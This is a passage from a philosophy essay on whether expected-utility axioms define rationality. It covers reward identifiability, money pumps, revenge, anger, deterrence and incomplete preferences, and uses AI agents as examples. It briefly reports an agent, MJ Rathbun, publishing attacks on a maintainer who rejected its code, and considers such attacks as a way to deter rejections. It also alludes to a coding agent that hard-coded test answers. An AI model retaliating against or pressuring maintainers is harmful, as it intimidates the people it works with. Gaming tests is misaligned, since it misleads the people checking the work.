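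With more structure, we can say which policies can be explained by a reward that ignores actions. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) studies control problems in which actions change the state linearly and rewards are quadratic. In these problems, such a reward exists for some policies but not others, and it is unique when it exists. We can also compare two agents that are assumed to have the same reward but face different circumstances. Depending on how their circumstances differ, the two policies may determine the reward up to a constant, or there may be no single reward that fits both.

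Someone can still defend the robot by describing the states in more detail. A recording of the robot's movements is part of the present state of the world, so utility could depend on what the recording shows. Shah doubts the restriction works unless the states are coarse enough to include only features people care about, which again means fixing the outcomes in advance. Coarse states also leave out fairness, since the mother's kitchen may look the same whether or not she tossed a coin.

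Some of Shah's critics reply that arguments about money pumps were always about states of the world, so his construction refutes a claim that nobody made. Shah agrees that people had states of the world in mind, but answers that this is an extra assumption that doesn't follow from the theorem. Other critics support the assumption by pointing out that developers often train AI systems by grading results, and a system that spent its time going in circles would get poor grades. That is a good reason to expect systems trained this way to care about results, but it comes from facts about training, not from the axioms.

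### Differences that could justify a preference

Broome's remedy is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. A variant allows outcomes to be divided in any way but requires the agent to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in such a way. Broome argues that without some rule like this, Transitivity excludes nothing. Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* also discusses this worry.

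The rule works well in easy cases. Suppose a chatbot recommends jazz over rock when the question mentions jazz first, and rock over jazz when it mentions rock first. If the order of the words is no reason to prefer either kind of music, Broome's rule doesn't let us make these recommendations consistent by supposing that the chatbot wants to recommend whatever comes first. Maurice's case is harder, because the consistency of his preferences depends on whether avoiding cowardice can justify choosing the mountains. We have to answer that question before we can apply a consistency axiom.

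Many decision theorists are unwilling to accept Broome's rule because it forbids some preferences taken alone. They follow David Hume in holding that rationality requires an agent's preferences to be consistent with each other but doesn't forbid any individual preference. Broome concludes that their position makes any pattern of choices rational. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) defends them by arguing that standard decision theory assumes the description of a problem already captures everything relevant to the agent. This frees the Humean position from contradiction, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to include in the description.

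Baccelli and Mongin object instead that a rule like Broome's can determine whether a redescription is acceptable, but it can't make a trivial one informative. Even if politeness is an excellent reason to take the smaller piece, the contraction property still doesn't constrain the guest's two choices.

### Preferring simple utility functions

Ronny Fernandez accepts Shah's construction but thinks it misses the connection between maximising utility and having goals. For him, the important question is whether treating a system as a maximiser is the best way to predict it. We can predict a chess program's moves more easily by asking what would help it win than by working through its code. For the twitching robot, a short program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts its behaviour. A program that modelled the whole world and picked the action with the highest utility would be longer and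 no more accurate.

This rightly excludes Shah's function, because we have to know the policy already to write the function down, so it can't tell us anything new about what the agent will do. But the best way to predict a system depends on who is predicting. Shah replies that some of his relatives have no better way to predict a laptop than to assume it is pursuing some goal. Fernandez also offers a version that doesn't depend on the observer, in which a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it treats it as a maximiser. The choice of programming language changes the length of that program by at most a constant, though Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that such a constant can be arbitrarily large.

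Their main result raises a deeper difficulty. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which scores each action in each state, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy π = p(R) and has to work out both parts. Many pairs fit the same policy:

- an agent with reward R that plans well
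- an agent with reward −R that always does the opposite of what planning well would recommend
- an agent with no preferences at all, whose planner produces π whatever the reward
- an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each action in π and 0 for any other, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward

The coding agent would have written the same lookup table whether it wanted the tests to pass and planned well, or wanted them to fail and planned as badly as possible. The last item on the list is close to Shah's function, scored one action at a time.

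We can't settle which pair is right by picking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Applying a pair's planner to its reward produces the policy and takes very little extra code, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The third and fourth pairs add almost nothing to the policy, so they are about as simple as a pair can be. Turning R into −R and reversing the planner takes only two minus signs, so the second pair is about as simple as the first. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help, and neither does measuring only the reward or only the planner.

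A description of a real person that most of us would accept is probably much longer. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate account of someone's planner would have to include the size of each such bias. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this part of their case but don't prove it, and the proofs of the rest assume a programming language in which the basic operations are short.

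The result matters more for judging an agent than for predicting what it will do. A chess program that tries to win makes the same moves as one that tries to lose but always picks the worst move for that goal, so Fernandez can use either description to predict the moves. But each good move is a success under the first description and a mistake under the second. We could rule out the second description by assuming that the agent is rational, but someone trying to find out whether an AI system is rational can't assume that.

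An observer who knows that an agent doesn't simply act against its own preferences can still get those preferences wrong. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) considers agents that discount later rewards, but not by the same factor at each step, as impatient people often do. Two reward functions can fit such an agent's behaviour equally well but have different optimal policies under a constant discount rate. An observer who wanted to help the impatient agent plan better therefore wouldn't know which policy to recommend.

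People nevertheless judge one another's aims and mistakes constantly, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others tend to want and what counts as roughly rational, which they call normative assumptions. Nobody can derive these assumptions from behaviour alone, and they aren't the same for everyone. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about Allais's choice problems in 1974, participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

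Evidence from inside an agent can sometimes show which of two opposite goals it has. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a full house. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confident manner, that he has the better hand. In this hand, the two goals are exact opposites. If Alice were a program, we could read its code to see whether it estimated the chance of winning from the cards and called when that chance was high, or estimated it from Bob's behaviour and called when it was low. We would still have to be sure that the variables meant what their names suggested, and the numbers inside a language model have no names.

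## When anger counts as rational

Suppose a man paid $50 to make someone who had insulted him lose $100. His choice could count as rational for three different reasons. He may have wanted revenge and found the price acceptable. He may have a known temper that deters most people from insulting him. Or anger may have changed his preferences for an hour, during which his choices were as consistent as anyone else's. People often confuse these explanations because each would make his choice rational, but they require different evidence, and none of them shows that his anger was justified.

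### Paying for revenge

Economists study costly revenge with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, offers another, the responder, a share of 100. If the responder accepts, they split the money that way, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who knew this would offer almost nothing.

Real proposers are more generous. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) brought together experiments with 875 offers. Of these, 71% gave the responder between 40% and 50% of the money, and only 3.8% gave her less than 20%. Responders often refused low offers, and refused less often as offers rose. Large sums made little difference. In one Indonesian experiment, the money was worth three months' income to the participants, and only 5% of proposers offered less than a fifth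 of it.

Fehr and Schmidt explain the refusals with a utility function. If a player gets x and the other player gets y, her utility is

U = x − a·max(y − x, 0) − b·max(x − y, 0).

The weight *a* measures how much the responder minds having less than the proposer, and *b* measures how much she minds having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that *b* is at least 0, less than 1 and no greater than *a*. If the proposer offers 20 and keeps 80, accepting leaves the responder 60 behind and gives her a utility of 20 − 60*a*. Refusing leaves both players with nothing, so her utility is 0. She therefore refuses when *a* is greater than 1/3.

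The same calculation works for any offer. If s is her share of the total, accepting a share below one half is worth s − a(1 − 2s), so she refuses whenever s is less than a/(1 + 2a). This threshold is 20% when a is 1/3 and 30% when a is 3/4. It stays below 50% however much she hates being behind, and she always accepts half or more because b is less than 1.

On this account, a responder who turns down 20 is giving up 20 to avoid an unequal split. Fehr and Schmidt stress that they relax only the assumption that players are selfish, not the assumption that they are rational. The form of the utility function is fixed and only the weights are free, which answers the possible objection that any taste can be added to a utility function afterwards. A responder who refuses 20 and accepts 30 must have a value of a between 1/3 and 3/4. If she then refuses 35, no value of a fits her choices.

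The function also has to work in other games. In one experiment, a single proposer faced several responders at once, and a random draw picked one of those who accepted. By the fifth round, 71% of the responders were willing to accept any offer. Fehr and Schmidt's function allows for this even if the responders hate getting less than others, because a responder who refuses when someone else is going to accept gives up her chance of the money without making the result more equal. Fehr and Schmidt warn that this was only one study with few independent observations.

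A sharper test is the impunity game, in which a refusal costs the responder her share but the proposer keeps his. Refusing 20 in this game gives her −80a, which is worse than 20 − 60a for every value of a, so nobody with this utility function should refuse. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (2023) compared the two games. Proposers didn't know which one they were playing, so their offers were similar in both. Responders refused 33.3% of unfair offers in the ultimatum game and 6.5% in the impunity game. Most of those who refuse in the ultimatum game evidently do so because it hurts the proposer or evens out the result, rather than because anger makes them refuse whatever the consequences. The utility function doesn't explain the refusals in the impunity game.

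The experiment doesn't show whether the responders were angry. Unfair offers may provoke stronger feelings when the responder can do something about them. But the utility function doesn't require anger, since a calm person can also dislike having less than someone else.

The model also does badly with the insulted man. If he and his insulter start with equal amounts of money, paying $50 to make the insulter lose $100 leaves him $50 poorer than before and $50 ahead of the insulter. His utility changes by −50 − 50b, so he should keep his money however large a is. If the insulter was already at least $50 richer, the payment makes sense for anyone whose a is greater than 1, but it would make sense without the insult too. The economist Matthew Rabin had proposed a model in 1993 in which people want to punish those who meant to hurt them. Fehr and Schmidt agree that intentions matter, but they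 left them out because Rabin's model could handle only simple two-player games.

Other experiments suggest that even in the ultimatum game, amounts of money don't fully describe the outcomes. In *Expect the Worst! Expectations and Social Interactive Decision Making* (2021), participants refused offers of €1 to €3 more often when the offers came from a group they expected to be generous. The review *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders* (2026) describes a study in which responders who had earned the money refused unequal offers more often than responders who had been given it. We can include "less than she expected" or "less than she earned" in the outcome, but each addition makes it easier to fit the theory to whatever a responder does.

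The revenge defence therefore succeeds if the man's other choices show that he has a taste for revenge, and if that taste could justify what he gave up to get it. The defence establishes that his act served his ends, which someone can accept while still thinking that revenge is a stupid thing to want.

### A temper that keeps thieves away

Responders who refuse low offers lose money each time, but they may raise the offers that everyone gets. Suppose 40% of responders refuse an offer of 20 and all responders accept 40. A selfish proposer expects 0.6 × 80 = 48 from offering 20 and gets 60 from offering 40, so he offers 40, which also benefits the responders who would have accepted 20.

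Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a person who can't back down may do better than one who can, because others adjust to what they know he will do. The economist Jack Hirshleifer later described emotions as guarantors of threats and promises. Robert Frank developed the idea in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), where he argues that anger commits people to punishing cheats they would let go if they calculated coolly.

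The argument is easiest to follow with numbers. A theft costs an owner 4, and retaliating costs him another 2, which he never gets back. Thieves always rob a calm owner, because they know he won't spend the 2, and he loses 4 each time. They avoid an irascible owner if they have noticed his temper. A fraction q of them fail to notice and rob him anyway, and he then loses 4 + 2 = 6. His average loss is 6q, so having a temper is better than being calm when

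6q < 4, or q < 2/3.

If a quarter of thieves fail to notice, he loses 1.5 on average, but if nine tenths fail to notice, he loses 5.4 and would be better off calm.

A calm owner who only looks irascible does better still. The same fraction of thieves rob him, but he avoids the further loss from retaliating, so he loses only 4q. This is a problem for the argument, because it gives every calm owner a reason to fake a temper. Suppose a thief gains 4 from a theft and loses 10 if the owner retaliates. If a fraction f of the owners who look irascible are faking, a thief who robs an irascible-looking owner gains 4 − 10(1 − f) on average, which is positive once f exceeds 0.6. Beyond that point, looking irascible no longer deters thieves, and owners with real tempers still lose by retaliating.

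Frank answers that emotions are hard to fake. Collins (2012), reviewing the book in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, doubts that they are hard enough to fake, since many psychopaths look trustworthy. Perhaps fakers do badly because people eventually find them out, but that would be an effect of reputation, and the emotional display would matter less. Frank does show that honest people and cheats can coexist. Cheats would thrive if everyone were honest, because nobody would bother to check, but if nearly everyone cheated, the few honest people would gain a lot by finding one another.

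Collins also thinks Frank underrates calculation. Suppose another thief is due next year and will hear how the owner reacted to this one. Spending 2 to retaliate now saves 4 next year, which is worthwhile, even without anger, for an owner who counts a loss next year as more than half as bad as the same loss now. An owner who counts it as only 40% as bad values the saving at 1.6 and lets the thief go. Anger would get this impatient owner to retaliate, and Frank thinks emotions matter most for people who discount the future heavily.

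The experiments don't settle how much anger contributes to refusals. If anger committed people to punishing regardless of the effect, we would expect a refusal rate much higher than the 6.5% observed in the impunity game. *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders* reports a meta-analysis in which responders refused more unfair offers when they expected others to be watching. They could have been calculating the effect on their reputation, or expecting an audience could have strengthened an emotion.

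The calculation does not require the agent to have feelings. A program like MJ Rathbun could deter maintainers from rejecting its code if they recognised it, knew it published attacks, and cared enough about them to give in. It would gain nothing from an attack under a name that nobody would see again.

### Whether the act of retaliation is rational too

Once the theft has happened, the irascible owner has lost 4. He can stop there or lose another 2 by retaliating. If he values revenge at more than 2, retaliating maximises his utility, and the revenge defence applies. The case is harder if he cares only about his losses and knows that nobody will hear what he does. His temper is still worth having, but retaliating in this case makes him worse off.

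The philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1984 that an act is rational if the disposition to perform it is rational. His example was nuclear deterrence, where a threat to retaliate may prevent an attack even though retaliating would achieve nothing. Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, traces the argument to the idea of an agent's integrity over time. If an agent rationally forms an intention and then carries it out without changing in between, it seems odd to say that she has become irrational. Kroon replies that if she rejects pointless destruction in every other situation, her integrity is already compromised when she forms the intention.

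Derek Parfit took the opposite view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), using an example based on Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly but extremely irrational, so threats don't affect him and the robber can't gain anything by making them. Taking the drug is rational. While it lasts, the man says that he loves his children and invites the robber to kill them, which is irrational. Parfit sees no contradiction, because it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. He would say the same about the owner, whose retaliation is a harmful effect of a useful temper.

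Suppose a pill could calm people instantly. Parfit's owner would gladly take it after a theft, because it would save him 2. But if thieves learned that he carried one, they would all rob him, so he is better off without it. Gauthier's owner could carry the pill safely, because he would regard retaliation as rational and would not take it. Parfit and Gauthier therefore disagree about whether a fully rational agent can make a credible threat without first disabling its own judgement.

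Gregory Kavka, another philosopher of deterrence, argues that a rational agent can't sincerely intend to retaliate if she knows she will have no reason to. To form that intention, she must first corrupt herself. On Kavka's view, a temper is useful precisely because it is a defect. Kroon disagrees with both Gauthier and Kavka. He accepts that retaliation would be irrational, but argues that a fully rational agent can still form and keep the intention to retaliate.

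Gauthier gave up his earlier position in 1994. According to Kroon, he now held that carrying out an "apocalyptic" threat would be irrational even if issuing it had been the best bet. This concession is more obvious for nuclear war than for theft, because an owner who spends 2 on one thief may meet many more and might see the expense as part of a policy that saves him money over the years.

The axioms of expected-utility theory apply to whatever options we compare, so they don't tell us whether to evaluate acts or dispositions. If the options are "have a temper" and "stay calm", having a temper has the higher expected utility whenever q is less than 2/3. If they are "retaliate now" and "let it go", letting it go is better by 2. Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality is a standard for whole programs, so an irascible program could be optimal even though it sometimes wastes money. But that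 doesn't make the waste a good choice at the time. I find Parfit's description clearer because it allows us to praise the temper without praising everything it leads to.

### Choosing consistently while angry

Anger might instead change how much a person values things, while leaving his choices consistent for as long as it lasts. Hermalin and Isen (2000) point out in *The Effect of Affect on Economic and Strategic Decision Making* that the standard economic model doesn't explicitly consider a decision-maker's current emotional state, and they build that state into a model of utility maximisation. They focus mainly on good moods, but anger can be added in the same way.

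When Punishment was worth 0.75 to the insulted man, he preferred to send the mediator rather than file a complaint. If an hour of brooding raises that value to 0.9, he files the complaint instead. He chooses what he prefers in each mood, but someone who recorded both choices without noting his mood would conclude that he had broken an axiom.

There is weak evidence that mood affects refusals in the ultimatum game. In *Music-induced Mood Biases Decision Strategies during the Ultimatum Game* (2016), 73% of participants refused every offer of a tenth of the money, and all of them accepted every equal split. For the offers in between, the effect of unfairness on refusals depended on the mood induced by the music (p = 0.047). This could come from a change in preferences or from poorer judgement. A better test would be to make people angry and then offer them many different splits. If anger only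 raises *a*, each person should still have one threshold, refusing everything below it and accepting everything above it.

Loewenstein (1996), in *Out of Control*, thinks that treating anger as a change of taste misses what is special about it. He groups anger with hunger, pain and drug cravings as "visceral factors", which he grants could formally count as inputs into tastes. But tastes change slowly, through experience and reflection, while anger comes and goes with circumstances and leaves no lasting change in what a person is disposed to do. Anger is also unpleasant in itself. Most people would clearly rather be calm than angry, all else being equal, whereas it is hard to say whether someone would be better off with different tastes.

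Visceral factors narrow attention as they grow stronger. Goods unrelated to the feeling lose their value, and so do other people's interests. The future also counts for less, but only for some goods. Hunger makes a person more impatient for food but not for money. Loewenstein thinks that people handle weak feelings fairly sensibly. When the feelings are moderately strong, people start to struggle with themselves, as they do when they put the alarm clock on the far side of the room. When the feelings are at full strength, people may not be deciding at all, as when a driver falls asleep at the wheel.

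Some angry behaviour is compatible with the axioms. A man who would give up almost anything for revenge still has a utility function, though an unusual one. He would violate Continuity only if no amount of anything else could offset even the smallest chance of losing his revenge. Behaviour that fails by the angry person's own standard is more serious evidence against the mood defence. Loewenstein says that uncontrolled anger produces ineffectual, impulsive acts, or leaves people unable to act. If a man wants to hurt a thief but punches through his own window instead, the high value he places on revenge does not make the act rational.

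The two can be told apart by how much the insulted man would have paid for revenge. If he would have paid $50 but not $500, his anger left him able to weigh costs. If he would have taken revenge at any price, and couldn't say afterwards what he was hoping for, Loewenstein's description fits better. Loewenstein thinks it is unresolved how much deliberation controls behaviour, and that the answer may be a compromise. He also tries to express the effects of visceral factors in the mathematics of decision theory, so he isn't rejecting the theory as a tool.

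Rick and Loewenstein (2008), in *The Role of Emotion in Economic Behavior*, distinguish the emotions people expect to feel later from those they feel while choosing. An investor who imagines her disappointment if a stock falls is predicting a consequence of buying it, which she can include in her utilities. If the insulted man paid because he expected to enjoy his revenge, that enjoyment belongs in the outcome too, and he could have been wrong about how much he would enjoy it. The anger he felt while choosing is harder to include, because it wasn't a consequence of anything he was choosing.

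### Mistakes that anger doesn't excuse

Even someone who accepts all three defences can find fault with an angry person who ignores evidence. Suppose an owner can't find his drill and thinks there is a 30% chance that his neighbour stole it. Retaliating is worth 5 to him if the neighbour is guilty and −2 if the neighbour is innocent. Its expected utility is 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 2 = 0.1, so he is just inclined to do it. Then he learns that the neighbour was away all week. He thinks this would be 10% likely if the neighbour were the thief and 60% likely if not. By Bayes' rule, the probability of guilt falls to

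(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 1/15,

and the expected utility of retaliating falls to about −1.5. If he is too angry to take in the alibi and retaliates anyway, he has failed by his own probabilities and his own utilities. How much he likes revenge doesn't matter, because it is already in the calculation.

This verdict depends on a rule for learning from evidence, which the four axioms don't include. Even with the rule, an owner who was certain of his neighbour's guilt from the start doesn't count as irrational under the theory, since no alibi could change his mind. We can call his certainty irrational only if we also require beliefs to fit the evidence, as many philosophers do. This requirement matters in practice because anger can create the belief that seems to justify it. *Emotion and Rationality* (2007), a review of psychological research, reports that emotional states distort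 beliefs and that people misjudge where their feelings come from. For example, a man who is angry about his commute may decide that his neighbour has been provoking him.

The other fault is making plans one can expect to reverse. Suppose an employee loses his temper with his manager every Friday and posts a letter of resignation. On Monday, calm again, he pays a courier $20 to get it back. Each choice suits his mood at the time, but he ends up with the same job and $20 less, which in either mood he would rank below never having posted the letter.

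If he knows on Friday what he will do on Monday, he should either hold back the letter or resign in a way that he can't undo. But he may not know. Loewenstein argues that people underestimate visceral factors that they aren't currently feeling, and a furious man may underestimate his own future calm in much the same way. This excuse becomes weaker once he has made the same mistake several times.

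Changing one's mind isn't a fault in itself. MJ Rathbun attacked Shambaugh and later posted an apology, but we could criticise it on this ground only if we had reason to think it could have predicted the apology. The irascible owner doesn't have the employee's problem either, because he does retaliate. If thieves knew that he always calmed down first, his temper wouldn't deter them.

### Whether there is anything to be angry about

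A person with consistent preferences and good evidence can benefit from being angry even when there is nothing to be angry about. Srinivasan (2018), in *The Aptness of Anger*, separates whether anger fits the situation from whether it does any good. She begins with a 1965 debate at the Cambridge Union, where James Baldwin argued that the United States had built its prosperity on the unpaid labour of Black Americans. William F. Buckley, a conservative editor, didn't deny the injustice, but he warned that anger about it would lead Black Americans to self-destruction.

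Srinivasan calls Buckley's kind of argument the counterproductivity critique. Some writers reply that anger is useful because it gives people energy and helps them see how others have wronged them. Srinivasan instead grants, for the sake of argument, that anger usually makes things worse, but argues that it can still be apt if it meets several conditions. There must have been a real moral violation, not merely something the angry person dislikes. The person must know about the violation and be angry because of it. The anger must also be proportionate, so lifelong fury at a friend who lied about enjoying a meal wouldn't be apt.

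Her best example is an unfaithful lover who says, "you shouldn't get angry because it's just going to make me cheat more". He may be right about the consequences, but his reply gives his partner another reason to be angry and doesn't address what he has already done.

Anger may be apt but ruinous for someone who would suffer for showing it. It can also be useful without being apt. The irascible owner's temper may save him money even if he flies into a disproportionate rage at a child who takes one apple. Srinivasan argues that when aptness and prudence conflict, critics of anger must explain why prudence should win. She adds that having to choose between apt anger and one's own interests is itself an injustice, which she calls affective injustice.

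Srinivasan claims that a betrayal gives its victim a reason for anger whether or not she values apt anger. Utilities represent only what an agent prefers, so giving apt anger a utility of its own would bring this reason into expected-utility theory only for a victim who does value it.

Srinivasan's account also affects the revenge defence. Martha Nussbaum, following Aristotle and the Stoics, holds that anger involves wanting the offender to suffer or thinking that he should. Srinivasan disagrees. A person whose friend has betrayed her may want the friend to recognise the wrong and feel bad about it, without wanting the friend to break a leg. The insulted man ranked Apology above Punishment, as we would expect if he mainly wanted recognition. If so, the punishment he paid $50 for was a poor substitute for what he wanted.

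The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed a different test. He counts an emotion as irrational if it rests on mistaken beliefs, or more precisely on a way of forming beliefs that tends to produce mistakes. The test does not presume in general that feeling nothing is more rational. If a person fears an approaching iron because he wrongly thinks it is hot, his fear is misplaced, and so is his calm if he wrongly thinks a hot iron is cool.

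The LessWrong post *Feeling (instrumentally) Rational* argues that anger is rational only insofar as it helps a person get what he wants. It calls judging emotions by the standards for beliefs a type error. Probability theory applies to beliefs, and none of its theorems implies that anyone should be sad when things get worse or angry when someone makes them worse. The post illustrates how an emotion can get in a person's way with someone who is so sad about a high probability of human extinction that she does less to prevent it and is tempted to persuade herself that the probability is low.

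Commenters raised two good objections. One said that instrumental rationality applies to actions and intentions, and that people don't choose their emotions, so judging emotions by their effects is a type error too. The author could answer that people can influence their emotions without choosing them, but then the attempt to influence an emotion is rational or irrational, not the emotion itself. Another commenter thought the disagreement was only about what to call rational or irrational. That seems right in the iron example, since both sides agree that the man should correct his belief and that his fear will probably go away when he does.

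The label matters more when someone has good evidence for a false belief. Suppose a usually reliable acquaintance wrongly tells a host that her friend promised to come to her party, and she is angry when the friend doesn't come. By Srinivasan's standard, her anger is excusable but not apt, because the friend did nothing wrong. By Yudkowsky's, it is rational, because she formed her belief sensibly. By the standard of the LessWrong post, whether it is rational depends on whether being angry does her any good. Expected-utility theory applies to her decision whether to send the friend an angry message, but not to the anger itself. To judge that decision, we need to know how probable she thought the promise was and what she hoped the message would achieve.

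## Deciding whether inconsistent preferences are a fault

Someone who violates the axioms can reply that "rational" is only a word and that she doesn't care whether it applies to her. Defenders of the axioms answer that her inconsistency will make her lose something she does care about. This criticism accepts her goals as they are, unlike the complaint that revenge is a stupid thing to want.

### Paying to end up where you started

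A travel-booking agent prefers hotel A to hotel B, B to C, and C to A. It holds a room at C and pays a dealer $1 to swap it for a room at B, which it prefers. It then pays $1 to swap B for A, and another $1 to swap A for C. It now holds the room it started with and is $3 poorer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a similar money-pump example with slices of pizza in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He calls such a strategy dominated, because another available strategy (here, refusing every trade) does strictly better. The argument doesn't show which hotel is best, since any of the six possible strict rankings would have saved the agent the $3.

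The pump works only under certain assumptions:

- The agent describes the hotels in the same way throughout. If "C after turning down A" is a different outcome from "C at the start", there may be no cycle.
- Money matters to the agent, but $1 is too little to reverse any of its preferences. The dollar can also stand for time. Someone who keeps preferring the next city in a circle of three will waste hours in taxis.
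- The agent doesn't foresee the whole series.
- Someone offers the trades.

*Why MEU?*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, shows that the agent will stop after the first trade if it foresees the series and knows that refusing a trade ends it. The agent can predict that it would accept the third trade, so accepting the second would leave it at C and $3 poorer, while refusing would leave it at B and $1 poorer. It prefers B, so it will refuse. It has no cause to regret the first trade, because it prefers having B for $1 to having C.

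In a version devised by the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, the dealer can still profit by coming back on three days in a row, whether or not the agent accepted the day before. On the third day, the agent will swap whatever room it holds for the next one in the cycle. The agent knows this on the second day, so it swaps then too, because doing so moves its final booking one step further, to a hotel it prefers. The same reasoning applies on the first day. The agent pays three times and ends up at C, even though it foresaw the whole series.

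### A weaker standard that allows cycles

The philosopher Arif Ahmed objects in *Rational choice* that this agent compares only two results at a time. Suppose it chose at the start among all the possible results: C for nothing, B for $1, A for $2, or C for $3. It might accept any of these except the last. It could then refuse the first day's offer, leaving at most two swaps, too few to reach the last result. Its preferences could still be cyclic whenever it had only two hotels to choose from.

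On Ahmed's definition, an agent's choices are rational if and only if no series of choices can lead it to a result that it would have rejected at the start. In symbols, for every decision tree T,

C\*(T) ⊆ C(T\*).

Here T\* is the set of all results available in the tree, C(T\*) contains those the agent would be willing to pick directly from T\*, and C\*(T) contains those it may reach by choosing step by step. Ahmed wants a standard that people who fail it have reason to care about. Anyone who violates this one can see, by her own values, that her choices may get her something she didn't want.

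The definition permits cyclic preferences, but it still rules some preferences out. Suppose a guest at a party would choose one glass of wine if she could have any amount, but takes the larger amount whenever she must choose between only two. The host offers her a glass and, if she accepts, a second, so she will end up with none or two. If she foresaw this, she would ask the host beforehand to stop her at one.

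The polite dinner guest also fails if we describe the pieces only by size. He would take the medium piece if offered a small, a medium and a large one together. But suppose he must first choose between two plates, one with a small and a medium piece and the other with a small and a large piece. If he never takes the larger piece on his plate, he gets the small one either way.

Under Ahmed's definition, the fault can also lie in a person's choices rather than their preferences. In a puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn, a man can accept $10,000 a week for 100 weeks, each time with a permanent increase in pain too small to notice. Each week he prefers to accept, and he ends up a millionaire in constant agony, an outcome he would never have chosen at the start. On the usual view, his preferences are irrational. Ahmed thinks the man can keep these preferences but must turn down the money at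 some point.

### Agents that can't compare two options

Defending completeness requires a different money-pump argument. Suppose a charity's AI adviser can't say whether teaching 100 people to read (A) is better or worse than helping 100 people live to sixty (B). It prefers A to teaching 99 people to read (A−), but it has no preference between A− and B either. It therefore isn't indifferent between A and B, since if it were, it would prefer B to A−. If it starts with A, it may switch to B and then to A−, which leaves one fewer person able to read for no gain.

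The philosopher Elliott Thornley points out that the adviser's preferences don't force it to make the second switch. It can follow a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After turning down A, it refuses A− and stays with B. This doesn't go against its preferences, since it doesn't prefer A− to B.

Thornley argues that the policy never requires such an agent to act against its preferences if the agent knows its future options and can reason backwards from them. Suppose the agent can take X now or go on to choose between Y and Z. It goes on only if at least one of them is no worse than X. If Y is worse than X, the policy rules out Y and leaves Z. The agent can't prefer Y to Z, because Z would then also be worse than X, and the agent would have had no reason to go on.

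Thornley concludes that no theorem shows that agents who don't maximise expected utility must pursue dominated strategies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about losses. Dutch book arguments show that badly chosen probabilities can lead a person to accept bets that lose whatever happens, but this constrains beliefs, not preferences. Yudkowsky thinks the real argument is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, but Thornley replies that it assumes Completeness and Transitivity. Yudkowsky describes his own demonstrations as intuitive arguments that such a theorem ought to exist. Some of Thornley's critics answer that every theorem has assumptions and that these are reasonable. That is a fair defence of the theorems, but critics who make it concede that the threat of loss doesn't establish Completeness by itself.

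Johan Gustafsson, whose book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends all four axioms, rejects Thornley's policy. He holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, a principle he calls decision-tree separability. Once the adviser has given up A, it can choose only between B and A−, and it has no reason to refuse A−. If taking A− isn't a mistake, but the two switches together are, then the mistake must have been giving up A. Gustafsson uses this principle to construct a money pump in which incomplete preferences do force the agent into a loss. He adds that the danger of being pumped can't by itself justify Thornley's policy, because an agent could avoid the danger just as well by completing its preferences.

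Thornley can grant much of this, because he is predicting what advanced AI systems will do, while Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires. A system with a good memory might follow the policy even if it has no reason to at the moment of choice. Thornley also accepts that such an agent will behave more and more like one with complete preferences as it turns options down, although the change may take a very long time.

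The disagreement over separability resembles Parfit and Gauthier's disagreement about the irascible owner. Someone who sides with Gauthier has no obvious reason to call it irrational for the adviser to stick to its earlier choice.

### Caring about the spread of outcomes

The case for Independence also depends on whether an agent may stick to a plan. Yudkowsky simplifies Allais's choices. The first is between $1 million for certain and a 90% chance of $5 million. The second is between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million. Most people take the certain million in the first and the 45% chance in the second. As with Allais's own figures, no utility function fits both answers. If $0 has a utility of 0 and $1 million a utility of 1, the utility of $5 million would have to be below 1.11 to fit the first answer and above 1.11 to fit the second.

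Yudkowsky turns this into a money pump by building the second choice from a coin toss followed by the first. If the coin lands heads, the player gets nothing. If it lands tails, she gets $1 million when a switch is set to "safe", or a 90% chance of $5 million when it is set to "risky". The switch starts at "safe". Before the toss, she prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million, so she pays a penny to move the switch to "risky". If the coin lands tails, she prefers the certain million and pays another penny to move it back. She is then two pennies worse off than if she had left the switch alone, and she would have been one penny worse off if the coin had landed heads.

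A player who foresees that she will move the switch back won't pay the first penny. She keeps her money but is left with the 50% chance of $1 million, which she likes less than the alternative. She would pay someone to glue the switch at "risky". By Ahmed's definition this is still a fault, and an appendix to *Rational choice* shows that the definition requires something close to Independence when outcomes are uncertain. Ahmed finds it odd that this less obvious principle should be required when Transitivity apparently isn't.

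Lara Buchak defends the popular answers in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She argues that an agent's utilities and probabilities don't settle how much weight it should give to the worst that could happen compared with the best. Rational agents can differ on this, as they differ in what they want. For a gamble with a probability p of a good outcome and otherwise a bad one, her rule gives the value

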